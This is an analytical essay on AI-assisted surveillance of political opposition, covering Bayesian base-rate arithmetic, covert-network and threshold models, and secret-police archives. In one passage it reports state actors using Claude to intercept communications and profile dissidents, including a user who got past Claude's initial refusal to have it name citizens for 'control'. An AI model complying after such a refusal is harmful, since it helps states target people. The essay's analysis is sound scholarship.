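# AI surveillance and the detection of organized opposition

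## The question, and how states watch their opponents

AI surveillance of political opposition is the use of automated systems to search through what people say, where they go and whom they contact, to find those organizing against the people in power. *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (Human Rights Watch, 2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 people whom officials in one prefecture of Xinjiang, in western China, had detained in "political education" camps. The reasons officials entered for the detentions included "switching off their phone repeatedly".

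A phone that is off reveals no location or calls, yet in this case the fact that it was off counted against its owner. Evasion is any behaviour meant to reduce what a watcher can learn, such as switching off a phone or encrypting messages. An evasion signal is what the watcher learns from the fact that someone is evading, whatever the evasion hides. The worry is that automation makes it easy to gather these signals from everybody at once, so that organized opposition can no longer form. Organized opposition here means people who coordinate over time to resist or remove those in power, as distinct from lone dissenters or a spontaneous crowd. If the worry is right, a ruler might stay in power for good, and so might an AI system that held power itself.

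### Three claims

That worry contains three separate claims: that surveillance finds opponents, that trying to evade it gives them away, and that detecting them keeps rulers in power. Any of them can be true where the others are false.

Surveillance can find opponents without detecting any attempt to hide. Informers for the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, infiltrated opposition groups (Bundesarchiv, *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*), and avoiding the telephone did not protect members from informers in their own group. Evasion can also give people away, even when the watcher cannot read their messages. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper et al., 2013), a guide for engineers, notes that an observer of encrypted traffic may still work out what type of traffic it is, and that the people behind it may become targets for further investigation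 as a result. But an evasion signal can be genuine and still nearly useless. Even if opponents switch off their phones more often than other people, most of the phones that are off at a given moment may belong to people who are asleep or at the cinema.

The link between detecting opponents and staying in power is weaker still. By 1989 the Stasi had about 189,000 informers, roughly one for every 90 East Germans. Yet *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) concludes that the ministry failed to adequately predict or suppress that year's revolution, and that it had encouraged the ruling party's resistance to reform by giving it a distorted picture of society. Rulers can also survive when detection fails. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts how Iran installed AI-driven street cameras after the protests that began in 2022, to catch women who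 broke the dress code. Millions of people still took to the streets in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

Entrenchment is a stronger condition than survival. Rulers are entrenched when the things that usually remove rulers, such as elections, coups, uprisings and splits among the powerful, can no longer remove them. East Germany's rulers stayed in power for four decades without becoming entrenched.

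### What a state needs in order to stop a group

To stop a group before it acts, a state must collect traces of what people do, link those traces to specific people, judge which of them matter, and then act against them. Detectability is the chance that a watcher with given data picks out a group or its members in time, and it depends on how well the first three steps go. A failure at one step can make the others useless. For example, even a perfect recording won't lead to an arrest if the state can't identify the speaker.

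Informers once collected much of the information states used to watch their opponents. In East Germany they passed on even intimate details about colleagues, friends and fellow pupils. Today people leave many of the traces themselves, because they talk, pay and travel with devices that keep records, and software can gather these in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of abuses the company found among users of its AI model Claude, illustrates how little labour this now takes. A single consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a platform capable of intercepting communications on all of the country's mobile networks and producing dossiers on targets. Metadata, the record of who communicated with whom, when, where and for how long, can be enough even if a state does not know what people said. In the Xinjiang list, officials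 justified one woman's detention by citing four calls, timed to the second, from a foreign number that belonged to her sister.

Clerks used to do the linking. The Stasi Records Archive, in *About the archives*, reports about 41 million file cards from some 5,700 indexes, including one of real names, one of aliases and one of cases. The obstacle to linking is the anonymity set, the group of people who look the same to the watcher and among whom a person can hide. Everyone in a masked crowd belongs to one such set, and each further fact, such as a phone number, a bus ticket or a way of walking, makes it smaller. Machines supply these facts quickly. In one operation that Anthropic uncovered, a user aligned with the Chinese government had taken messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and used Claude to match identities across platforms. Facial recognition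 identifies people in the street. *The global net* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on digital surveillance, cites a report from the outlet Tech Policy Press that Indian police used facial recognition to identify and arrest people on their way to protests.

Judging which people matter used to require officers who had read the files, and language models can now do much of that reading. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and selected 39 opposition accounts to monitor. Operators in China used the model to score posts and news articles by political sensitivity. Claude initially refused a request from another Chinese user, who then got it to name 10 private citizens for what the security services call "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring of someone's movements. A Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs shrank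 from many teams of analysts to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that such tools make surveillance cheaper and more efficient but do not fundamentally change whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). Most of the people on these lists belong to communities that the same governments were already watching.

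People still take most of the action against opponents. In Xinjiang a computer system apparently flagged people, and officials then decided whom to detain. Officials' choice of method depends on what they know. Targeted repression punishes identified individuals, while indiscriminate repression punishes whole groups or areas without establishing who did what. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, says stable dictatorships avoid indiscriminate repression because it can bring foreign sanctions, lost production, mass backlash and splits within the elite. A ruler who can't identify opponents can also buy off the population with welfare and public works that reach everybody. That wins over moderate opponents, without whom the radicals cannot mount much of a protest. On Xu's account, better surveillance lets the ruler spend less on this and arrest the radicals instead.

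### Why opponents are hard to pick out

Committed opponents and many people who merely agree with them conceal their real political views in public out of fear or prudence, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment* (Steinert, 2023) argues that a greater risk of punishment gives everyone more reason to conceal dissent, so trying to identify opponents makes them harder to identify.

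Steinert treats repression as a sorting task that can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a nonmember of the targeted group whom the watcher flags, and a false negative is a member whom the watcher misses. Precision is the share of flagged people who belong to the group, and recall is the share of the group's members whom the watcher catches. With a given amount of information, a regime can usually improve one only by worsening the other. Steinert argues that a regime that tolerates no opposition will imprison doubtful cases, while one that mainly wants to keep its costs down will imprison only confirmed members. Better intelligence should then lead the intolerant regime to imprison fewer people, since it can clear some of the doubtful cases, and the cost-conscious regime to imprison more.

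The ratio of false positives to true positives depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the watched population that belongs to the group. Because there are few organizers, even a small error rate among everyone else can produce a list of mostly innocent people.

### Two views of automation

On one view, automation could leave opposition nowhere to hide. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, make sense of all the world's electronic communications, and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so. It could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming", and the ruler could crush them before they grew. Amodei thinks that present autocracies are limited in their cruelty because they need people to carry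 out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Machines would remove that limit, and also the older need for people to read the files. He does not expect countermeasures to save the population, because a defence would require comparably powerful AI, which people under such a government would not have. Xu's theory lends support to a more modest version, in which a dictator uses digital surveillance to learn who his real enemies are.

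Anastasopoulos and Lian expect AI searches for dissidents to produce mostly false alarms and resentment. Any probabilistic system needs a threshold above which it labels a person risky. A low threshold leads police to harass innocent people, who learn that obedience does not protect them, while a high one lets real organizers slip through. They argue that better software cannot remove this tradeoff because dissidents are rare, citizens change their habits once they learn what the system looks for, and officials and vendors distort the data. In their hypothetical example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches most of the ten but also flags thousands of others. Rulers do benefit from exaggerating what the system can see, since people who believe them censor themselves. But this feigned loyalty also misleads the ruler, and fear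 can turn to anger once people have seen the system fail. Anastasopoulos and Lian grant that AI is good at confirming someone's identity when the state already has a suspect, but they doubt that it can find suspects among millions of ordinary citizens.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can settle the arithmetical part of this disagreement by showing how common hiding must be among opponents, and how rare among everyone else, before it exposes a group. A model cannot establish whether any real country meets those conditions.

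Secret police archives provide better factual evidence because they record what the police knew, about whom and from what source. But they are incomplete. The Stasi tried hardest to destroy the records it was still using in 1989, and about 15,500 bags, boxes and crates of torn and shredded documents remain. Even a complete archive would have no files on groups the police never noticed.

Some states have searched a population's data by computer to find a hidden group. Records of these programmes can show what the searchers looked for and sometimes whom they caught, but each programme is a single case, and often the only account of its success comes from the agency that ran it. Population-wide flagging systems like the one in Xinjiang show that some states treat apparent evasion, such as switching off a phone, as grounds for suspicion, but not whether the suspicion is justified. A list of detainees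 does not record how many people switched off their phones and stayed free, or whether the detainees were organizing anything. Without both facts, nobody can tell how well a switched-off phone indicates organized opposition.

Machine learning experiments measure accuracy directly, on data for which the researchers already know the right answers. That accuracy may not hold for people who have reason to hide and who change their behaviour to avoid detection. Documented uses are closer to real conditions, but they are a selective sample. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and it can see only what people do with its own models. These cases show that governments automate this work, but not how often they do so or how many organizers they find.

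Statistical studies compare many places and years, so they can show whether more surveillance goes together with more arrests or less protest. But researchers rarely observe what a government knew. Steinert points out that studies of civil wars have used stand-ins for this knowledge, such as territorial control or the amount of unforested land. A fall in protest is also ambiguous, because the police may have caught the organizers or everyone else may have stayed home out of fear. No dataset includes a ruler who has stayed in power permanently, so researchers have to extrapolate to draw any conclusion about entrenchment.

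Researchers can study the fear through surveys and experiments, by asking people what they would avoid saying or doing under observation, or by varying what they believe about who is watching. Preference falsification again weakens both methods, because a person who hides his views from the police may well hide them from an interviewer.

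## Models of when hiding gives a group away

A watcher learns something from evasion only if opponents evade more often than other people do. How much the watcher learns depends on the size of that difference and on how many opponents there are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two.

Suppose that a country has *N* people, of whom *G* belong to the group that the watcher wants to find. A share *h* of the members evade, and so does a share *f* of everyone else. The watcher then sees *hG* evaders who are members and *f*(*N* − *G*) who are not. Dividing one number by the other gives the odds that any one evader is a member:

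posterior odds = *G* / (*N* − *G*) × *h* / *f*

The fraction *G* / (*N* − *G*) is the prior odds that a person picked at random is a member. The fraction *h* / *f* is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as common evasion is among members as among everyone else. If members and non-members evade equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing someone evade does not change the odds that they are a member.

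### Ten million people and a thousand organizers

Suppose a country of 10 million people has 1,000 organizers, and that 60% of the organizers and 1% of everyone else evade surveillance. Organizers are then 60 times as likely to evade as other people, which is a likelihood ratio of 60. The prior odds that someone is an organizer are 1 to 9,999, so the posterior odds for someone who evades are only about 1 to 167. A state that flags every evader gets a list of about 100,600 people. Only 600 of them, or 0.6%, are organizers, although that is almost 60 times the share in the whole population.

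Precision depends far more on how rare evasion is among everyone else than on how consistently the organizers hide. If all 1,000 organizers evaded, precision would rise only to 1%. If only 0.01% of other people evade, about 1,000 of them end up on the list with the 600 organizers who evade, and precision rises to about 37%. An evader is more likely than not to be an organizer only if fewer than 600 other people in the whole country are evading.

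A second trace can have the same effect as rarity. Suppose that 60% of organizers and 1% of others also show some other suspicious behaviour, and that the two traces are independent within each population. The likelihood ratios then multiply to 3,600. Flagging only people who show both traces gives a precision of about 26%, even though neither trace is very useful by itself. However, the watcher misses more organizers, because only 360 of them show both.

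| Who evades, and how the watcher flags people | Organizers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of organizers, 1% of others | 600 | 99,990 | 0.6% |
| All organizers, 1% of others | 1,000 | 99,990 | 1.0% |
| 60% of organizers, 0.01% of others | 600 | 1,000 | 37.5% |
| Two independent traces, each at 60% and 1% | 360 | 1,000 | 26.5% |
| Three independent traces, each at 60% and 1% | 216 | 10 | 95.6% |
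| Two traces, but 30% of ordinary people with one also have the other | 360 | 29,997 | 1.2% |

The last row of the table shows what goes wrong when traces are correlated. A person who installs one privacy tool is more likely to install another, whatever their politics. If 30% of the ordinary people who show the first trace also show the second, then among people with the first trace, the second is only twice as common in organizers as in everyone else. It therefore doubles the odds that a person is an organizer, while an independent trace would multiply them by 60. An analyst who assumed independence would believe that about one in four people on the list was an organizer, when the true figure was closer to one in 84. If both traces always come from the same app, the second adds no information.

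Correlation among the organizers has the opposite effect. The same 600 organizers might show both traces, perhaps because they all follow the same security training. If ordinary people still show the traces independently, the watcher keeps all 600 organizers and precision returns to about 37%. The watcher also has to estimate these rates. He can count how many ordinary people switch off their phones, but he can learn how often organizers do so only from those he has already caught, who may hide less well than the rest.

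Anastasopoulos and Lian expect a search of a whole population to produce mostly false alarms. The arithmetic supports this, at least when the search relies on one common behaviour, but it does not support their view that better software cannot change the result. Software that combines several unrelated records about every citizen can reduce the share of alarms that are false, though it is limited by how many truly unrelated records exist. The same arithmetic applied to SKYNET, a US programme that searched phone records in Pakistan.

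Low precision may not matter much to a state either, depending on what it does with the list. A list of 100,600 people contains 60% of the organizers in 1% of the population, so it is a useful starting point for further investigation if that takes few resources. A regime of the kind Steinert calls intolerant of any opposition might simply detain everyone on the list.

The state can also start with a smaller population. Consider a university with 10,000 students, 100 of whom are organizers. With the same rates of evasion, 60 organizers and 99 other students evade, so precision is about 38%. Precision is higher because the base rate of organizers is a hundred times higher, even though evasion is no rarer. This is one reason why the same behaviour can be weak evidence in the general population and fairly strong evidence in a community that the state already suspects, provided that the suspicion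 has some basis. If organizers are no more common in that community than elsewhere, precision falls back to 0.6%, and almost everyone the state flags is an innocent member of the community.

### When ordinary people hide too

The share of ordinary people who evade surveillance depends on what tools they have and what happens to people who use them. Dingledine and Mathewson, in *Anonymity Loves Company* (2006), discussed this for anonymity networks such as Tor, which they were developing. Tor relays a user's traffic through several servers so that no single server can link the user to the site he is visiting. Someone watching the traffic may see that Alice, Bob and Carol are connected to Tor, but ideally cannot work out which of them is in contact with Dave. Each new user enlarges this anonymity set and so protects the existing users, even those who never exchange a message with him.

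An organization cannot get this protection from a network that only it uses, because every connection would point back to it. A presentation by the Tor Project (2009) gives the example of a private network with 25 users, where anyone who sees a connection knows that it came from one of those 25.

How well a system protects its users' anonymity depends on who they are as well as how many there are. Dingledine and Mathewson imagine a person who is the only user of a system and therefore has no anonymity. If a thousand Communists join, he is anonymous, but everyone thinks he is a Communist. If a thousand random citizens join instead, he becomes hard to profile. In Bayesian terms, the Communists hide which user sent a given message but raise the odds that any given user is a Communist. This is poor protection against a government willing to punish every user. Dingledine and Mathewson similarly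 warn that a disreputable network attracts powerful attackers who may not mind exposing everyone on it to find a few.

*Anonymity Loves Company* also explains why a large anonymity set can protect people less than its size suggests. If a watcher is 98% sure that Alice is the person he wants, and gives Bob and Carol a 1% chance each, the anonymity set has three members but barely protects Alice. Users who write in an unusual language or choose unusual settings split the anonymity set into smaller ones. On fast networks such as Tor, an attacker who can watch both ends of a connection can match the timing of the traffic, and then the other users provide no cover. The paper is a position paper based on reasoning and experience of building such systems, and it does not measure how many people a government identified.

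Game theorists would analyse this as a signalling game, in which one player knows something about himself that the other does not, and chooses an action that the other can see and respond to. Here a citizen knows whether he is an organizer and chooses whether to evade surveillance, and the ruler sees the choice. In a separating outcome, organizers evade and ordinary citizens do not, so the ruler can tell them apart. In a pooling outcome, everyone makes the same choice, so the ruler learns nothing from it.

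The outcome depends on how much trouble evasion takes. Organizers value concealment highly because discovery could mean prison, while most ordinary citizens value it a little. If evasion is worth the trouble even for ordinary citizens, everyone evades, and evasion no longer distinguishes organizers from anyone else. If it is worth the trouble only for organizers, only they evade. If it is not worth the trouble even for organizers, nobody evades, and organizers have to communicate in the open or not at all.

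A ruler can therefore make evasion a useful signal again by banning or penalizing it. Suppose that 30% of ordinary citizens and 90% of organizers use a VPN, a service that hides which sites a person visits from the local network. In the country of 10 million, that makes 3 million users, of whom 0.03% are organizers. The government then bans VPNs. Use drops to 0.1% among ordinary citizens but only to 60% among organizers, who have more to lose by giving up their VPNs. About 10,600 users remain, and 5.7% of them are organizers, almost 190 times the share before the ban. The government does not have to decrypt any messages to achieve this.

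Such a ban works only if ordinary people obey it. If most of them ignore it, the state has more offenders and no better idea of which ones matter. Defaults also affect what hiding reveals, because most people keep whatever settings their software comes with, as Dingledine and Mathewson observe. A product that hides all its users by default therefore makes hiding uninformative. To make it informative again, a government has to act against the whole product, and so against everyone who uses it for work or to talk to their family.

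A fully separating outcome is also unlikely to last. Once evasion reliably leads to arrest, organizers do better to stop evading and look like everyone else. But as they stop, evasion becomes weaker evidence and the ruler has less reason to arrest evaders, which makes evasion safer again. The likely result is that some organizers evade and evasion remains real but modest evidence of organizing. A ruler can delay the adjustment by keeping secret which behaviours count as suspicious, but then ordinary people cannot avoid those behaviours either and keep producing false positives.

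### Why a group is easier to find than a person

An organizer also has to worry about everyone he works with. If each member has an independent 2% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of *n* members is exposed is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 10% for a group of 5, 45% for a group of 30 and 87% for a group of 100. The risk accumulates over time in the same way. If the 2% is a monthly risk, a group of 5 has a 70% chance of having at least one member exposed within a year.

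Members of a group rarely face independent risks, because they tend to use the same tools and trust the same people. If all 30 members depend on one messaging service with a 2% chance of being compromised, and face no other risk, there is a 98% chance that no one is exposed. That chance is higher than if each member faced a separate 2% risk, but a compromise of the service exposes all 30 at once.

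Once the police identify one member of a group, evasion by his contacts also becomes more revealing. Suppose they identify an organizer who has 50 contacts, 5 of whom are organizers too. The base rate among these contacts is 10%, compared with 0.01% in the country as a whole. With a likelihood ratio of 60, a contact who evades has an 87% chance of being an organizer. This figure is probably too high, since friends often use the same apps whether or not they share a cause. If 20% of the contacts who aren't organizers also evade, the likelihood ratio falls to 3 and the chance to 25%. Even so, evasion can be far more useful to the police in a search of 50 people than in a search of 10 million, where it is almost useless.

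### Secrecy and efficiency

A group can limit this damage by reducing contact between its members, but this makes it harder for them to coordinate. Jaspers (2019) notes that research on illegal networks often presents concealment and communication as opposites. In *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) modeled this dilemma mathematically. They treated an organization as a set of people joined by links and looked for the pattern of links that best balances secrecy against efficiency.

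Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism*, set out the measures. Efficiency depends on how many steps a message needs to get from one member to another. For *n* members it is

*I* = *n*(*n* − 1) / (sum of the shortest distances between all pairs, counted in both directions)

This equals 1 when everyone is in direct contact with everyone else, and it falls towards 0 as messages have to pass through more hands. Secrecy is the share of the organization that can expect to stay hidden after the watcher identifies one member:

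*S* = sum over all members of *α* × *u*

Here *α* is the probability that a particular member is the one the watcher identifies, and *u* is the share of the network that stays hidden when that member is identified. The best network has the highest product *S* × *I*.

In the simplest version, every member is equally likely to be identified, and the watcher then discovers each of an identified member's links with probability *p*. Lindelauf and colleagues found that the best structure is either a complete network, in which everyone talks to everyone, or a star, in which everyone talks only to one central person. The complete network scores higher when *p* is below 50% and the star when *p* is above 50%, whatever the size of the group. For ten members and a *p* of 20%, the complete network scores 0.72 and the star 0.48. When *p* is 80%, the complete network scores 0.18 and the star 0.42.

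Better surveillance thus harms the group before it leads to any arrests. As *p* rises from 20% to 80%, the best score the ten members can achieve by reorganizing falls from 0.72 to 0.42, and their efficiency falls from 1 to 0.56.

The star's weakness is that its central person is in touch with everyone and so is probably easier to notice. In a second version of the model, members with more links are more likely to be identified, and the watcher then discovers all of an identified member's links. For ten members, the star scores 0.29 in this version, down from 0.40 when everyone is equally noticeable. The best structures in this version are rings with extra links, wheels and loosely connected cells. In a later model, from *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020), a leader chooses both the network and her own place in it. In the best designs, some members have no links, while the rest form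 either a circle or a core with a periphery.

Chuang and D'Orsogna also report an estimate for groups in which everyone knows everyone. If the watcher detects each link with probability *p*, such groups are likely to be discovered once they have about 1/(2*p*²) members. That is 50 members when *p* is 10% and about 13 when *p* is 20%. If the estimate is right, doubling *p* cuts the size at which a group is likely to be discovered to a quarter.

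#### How well real groups fit

The evidence on whether real groups behave like this is mixed. *On heterogeneous covert networks* applied the framework to the Jemaah Islamiyah cell that carried out the 2002 Bali bombing and found that it could explain most aspects of the network, but had to extend it because some contacts put the group at more risk than others. Chuang and D'Orsogna describe less favourable evidence from the groups behind several attacks in South East Asia and the Madrid attack. These groups became denser as the attack approached, and seem to have done little to reorganize for secrecy. One explanation is that people who feel safe put their effort into the task, and that reorganizing a group of friends takes time and effort. Groups do seem to change under pressure. Al-Qaeda became less dense and more decentralized under the scrutiny that followed September 11.

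Price-fixing conspiracies are a nonviolent comparison. Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner studied the secret agreements among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. The case involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines, according to OpenScienceASAP's review of *The Social Organization of Conspiracy*. They concluded in 1993 that the need for concealment had shaped these networks more than the need for efficiency, although the amount of information that participants had to handle also mattered. In *How a cartel operates* (2017), Ponce and Roldán found that a cartel of graphite electrode makers had few links and a decentralized structure, which they think may reflect a deliberate effort to communicate less.

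All these studies share a weakness, which is that they cover only groups that were caught. *Conspiracies as Structure and Perception* points out that researchers usually reconstruct such networks from individual investigations, so they cannot account for differences in how closely outsiders were watching. A dense network in the files might mean that the group was careless, or that careful groups never got into the files.

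A structure built for secrecy can itself become an evasion signal. The Daily Star describes a study in which the researcher Brandy Aven compared communications about three legitimate projects at the energy company Enron with those about three corrupt ones. The corrupt projects had a wheel-and-spoke pattern, with a small informed group at the centre and people around it who had no contact with one another. Someone might have noticed this pattern just from seeing who e-mailed whom, without reading the messages. But six projects at one company are too few to show how common the pattern is elsewhere. A manager who deals separately with a dozen suppliers produces much the same pattern, so the base-rate problem applies to unusual networks as well as unusual people. Computer scientists have also written algorithms that disguise a leader's position in a network.

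Detecting a group's central figures may not be enough to break it up, either. *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009) modeled networks that balance secrecy against communication, and found that they hold up well when the authorities remove their most connected members.

### Revolts without an organization

Some revolts may have no organization to detect. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. The two of them bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. They need no plan, leader or prior contact.

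If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to be the second, so the riot ends. The two crowds are almost identical, and a survey of average discontent would not distinguish them. In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is at most *x*, and *r* is the share rioting now, then the share rioting in the next period is *F*(*r*), and the riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

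The same sensitivity appears with less artificial numbers. Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. When the standard deviation is small, the riot stalls at about six people, but when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. Chance also matters. If crowds of 100 form at random from a city where each threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common, 37% of them contain nobody who would start a riot, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody who would join in. Even an agency that knew every resident's threshold could not predict whether a particular crowd would riot without knowing who was in it.

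Kuran combined this idea with preference falsification to explain revolutions. Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, argues that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist rule misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Their governments looked invincible, but open opposition could grow very quickly once enough people lost their fear of showing it. He predicts that revolutions will keep surprising the world. The Arab uprisings of 2011 fit this prediction in at least one respect. Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* traces them to a Tunisian vegetable seller who set himself on fire after the police humiliated him.

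If revolts start like this, a state that catches every organizer can still fall. But a state that can recognize unusually defiant individuals may be able to prevent a revolt without finding any group. In Granovetter's first crowd, detaining one person in advance stops the riot at the number of people he was waiting for. If the police choose that person at random, the riot stops at about 50 people on average, and if they happen to choose the one who would have started it, there is no riot. Detaining one person works less well when several people share each threshold. With two people at every level from 0 to 99, everyone else still riots whichever person is detained.

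Surveillance can also raise the thresholds. Granovetter assumes that joining a riot becomes less risky as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any particular rioter. Cameras that can identify everyone in the square weaken that assumption, since the police can arrest people the following week. If each person in the first crowd then needs one more person to have joined before they do, nobody has a threshold of 0 and the riot never starts. Surveillance can have this effect even if the state finds nobody beforehand, as long as people believe it will find them afterwards.

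It is harder to say whether a ruler could foresee the revolt. Communist governments did try to measure private opinion. According to Kuran's notes, the Czechoslovak government reminded readers of its opinion research bulletin not to share the contents even with friends and acquaintances. An AI system that could infer views that people never express, as Amodei expects, would give a ruler much better information than those polls. But in Granovetter's examples the outcome depends on tiny differences between individuals, so knowing roughly how many people are discontented may not be enough to predict when they will act, though it might be enough to decide where to station the police.

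Revolutions may also need more organization than Granovetter's crowd does. Economists have long puzzled over why anyone joins a revolt, since people who stay at home share in the benefits if it succeeds without taking the risks. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) calls this the paradox of revolution. In the model in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010), a revolutionary vanguard uses violence to change people's beliefs about how widespread opposition is. Where a revolt depends on such a vanguard, the state again has a group to look for, and everything that makes groups detectable applies to the vanguard.

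Nobody needed to detect the leader of Iran's revolution of 1978–79, Ayatollah Khomeini, who directed the mobilization from exile. Yet Kuran (1989) writes that neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah's government to collapse, and that its fall surprised Khomeini himself. They had all misjudged how many other Iranians were ready to join him.

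## What secret police archives show about hidden opposition

When a regime falls or a lawsuit forces a police department to open its files, researchers can sometimes compare what the police knew about a group with what the group was doing. Most of these files date from before mass digital surveillance, when officers followed people, opened letters, tapped telephones and recruited informers.

### Police who lost sight of a group they were watching

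A group of African Americans founded the Republic of New Africa (RNA) in Detroit in March 1968. They wanted reparations for slavery and an independent black nation on the territory of five American states. Police intelligence units known as Red Squads monitored the group through informers and electronic surveillance, and police raided its gatherings and arrested its members.

Sullivan and Davenport (2018), in *Resistance is mobile*, used weekly data for 1968 to 1971 from police files and the RNA's own papers. They found that raids and arrests pushed the group towards tactics and forms of organization that were harder to observe. Covert surveillance then failed to identify what the members were doing or who they were. The result held when they controlled for how active the group was and how much effort the police put into surveillance. It contradicts the assumption of many researchers that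 arrests and surveillance help each other, since surveillance tells officers whom to arrest.

Their explanation is that a group can learn about surveillance from the open repression that follows it. If officers arrive at a meeting that only the participants knew about, the participants can infer that one of them is an informer or that someone is listening in. Police therefore risk losing a source when they act on its intelligence, but they get little benefit from the intelligence if they never act on it.

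This result counts against the claim that evasion gives people away, at least when the watchers are human. The Red Squads already knew that the RNA existed and almost certainly noticed that it was becoming more secretive. But they needed details such as where it now met and who had joined, and they could not learn these from its secrecy.

The study covers one fairly small organization in a democracy, where the police could not detain everyone they suspected. The weekly data show the order in which events happened but cannot rule out every other explanation. For example, the police might have carried out some raids because they already expected to lose an informer.

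Although the RNA became harder to watch, it still lost members and became less active. Fear of infiltration, internal disputes and its failure to gain any territory weakened it from within. In *The rebel alliance strikes back* (2017), Sullivan and Davenport found that members who had personally experienced repression became more likely to take part in later challenges to the authorities, while the others withdrew. This may partly explain why the police learned less, since the people who stay in a group after a raid are probably its most committed members and may also be its most careful.

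### Skills learned under an earlier regime

Groups can also carry what they learn from one regime to the next. In *The Phoenix Effect of State Repression*, Finkel (2015) argues that some Jewish groups sustained armed resistance during the Holocaust because they already had the skills to work underground, while groups without those skills quickly failed. He argues that targeted (or "selective") repression is more likely than indiscriminate repression to produce people with such skills. A plausible reason is that it leaves survivors who have seen which mistakes led to arrest.

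Finkel's *Resistance in the ghettoes*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, mainly compares eastern Poland with the rest of the country. In eastern Poland, Jewish communists had faced targeted repression between the wars, and Zionists, who wanted a Jewish homeland in Palestine, faced it after the Soviet Union occupied the region in 1939. Both groups therefore had experience of underground work when the Germans arrived in 1941. Zionists in the rest of Poland, which Germany occupied in 1939, had no such experience. Finkel argues that Jews in the two parts of the country otherwise had the same culture, experience and organizations.

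Underground groups tried to leave few written traces, so Finkel counted uprisings, which outsiders noticed and remembered even when every fighter died. Uprisings took place in 23 of the 317 ghettos in eastern Poland, or 7.3%, compared with 4 of the 360 in the rest of Poland, or 1.1%. The Soviet Union within its 1939 borders had 3 uprisings in 328 ghettos. Organizing an uprising took sustained preparation, so each one implies that a group had escaped detection for some time.

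Finkel also ran a regression that controlled for the size of the ghetto, how long it existed, whether it had a wall or fence, and how people in the town had voted before the war. Being in eastern Poland multiplied the odds of an uprising by about 4.4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1 to about 21, so the data are compatible with a huge effect or none. The number of local members of the Zionist Organization was a clearer predictor.

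That second result makes the first harder to interpret. Zionists generally preferred a symbolic last fight inside the ghetto, while communists preferred to smuggle people out to the forests. An uprising therefore reflects a group's goals as well as its skill, and a ghetto where communists hid perfectly and got people out would count as one without an uprising. The regression has no direct measure of skill, as Finkel acknowledges, and no measure of how close each ghetto was to forests or partisans. His comparison of individual ghettos is more direct evidence. In Kraków, in the west, the Zionist underground wanted to rebel but was weak and unskilled, and it failed to do so. In Białystok, in the east, experienced Zionists rebelled and persuaded the communists to join them.

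If Finkel is right, targeted repression has a drawback that Xu's theory leaves out. A ruler who uses better surveillance to arrest the radicals also teaches the ones he misses. This drawback shrinks as he misses fewer of them, and it would disappear if he caught everyone.

### Informers

The Stasi called its informers its "main weapon against the enemy" in a 1979 directive. In the 1980s it had around 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 informers, or about 0.5% and 0.84% of the population, according to *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019).

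Other counts are higher, such as the 189,000 informers reported for 1989, probably because they differ in whom they include. Steinert's breakdown by task shows that about 19% of informers were loyal administrative officials and 18% provided logistical support. About 62% belonged to the categories mainly responsible for watching dissidents in their area, or roughly 117,000 people if the total was 189,000.

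Stasi officers chose whom to recruit and generally turned away volunteers. They told informers to carry on with their normal lives, because an informer was useful only as long as friends and colleagues still confided in him. When the Stasi suspected someone, it opened an "operative identity check" to find out whether the person was hostile to the state. If it found concrete evidence, it moved the case to a more serious category, which could end in imprisonment or in recruitment as an informer. Dissidents who were recruited gave the Stasi access to other dissidents.

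Poland's communist secret police recruited Catholic priests. Officers looked for priests who drank or were in conflict with their bishops, and collected compromising information to pressure them. Some of these priests used confession to learn parishioners' secrets, which the police used to blackmail the parishioners into informing as well. In the region around Katowice, the network grew from 2 informers to 14 in the first two months of 1952.

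In *Undermining Resistance*, Sullivan (2016) used confidential records of Guatemala's National Police from 1975 to 1985. He found that government forces anticipated protests by identifying the work that new groups must do to start and sustain them. The forces repressed such organizing especially when groups demanded radical change.

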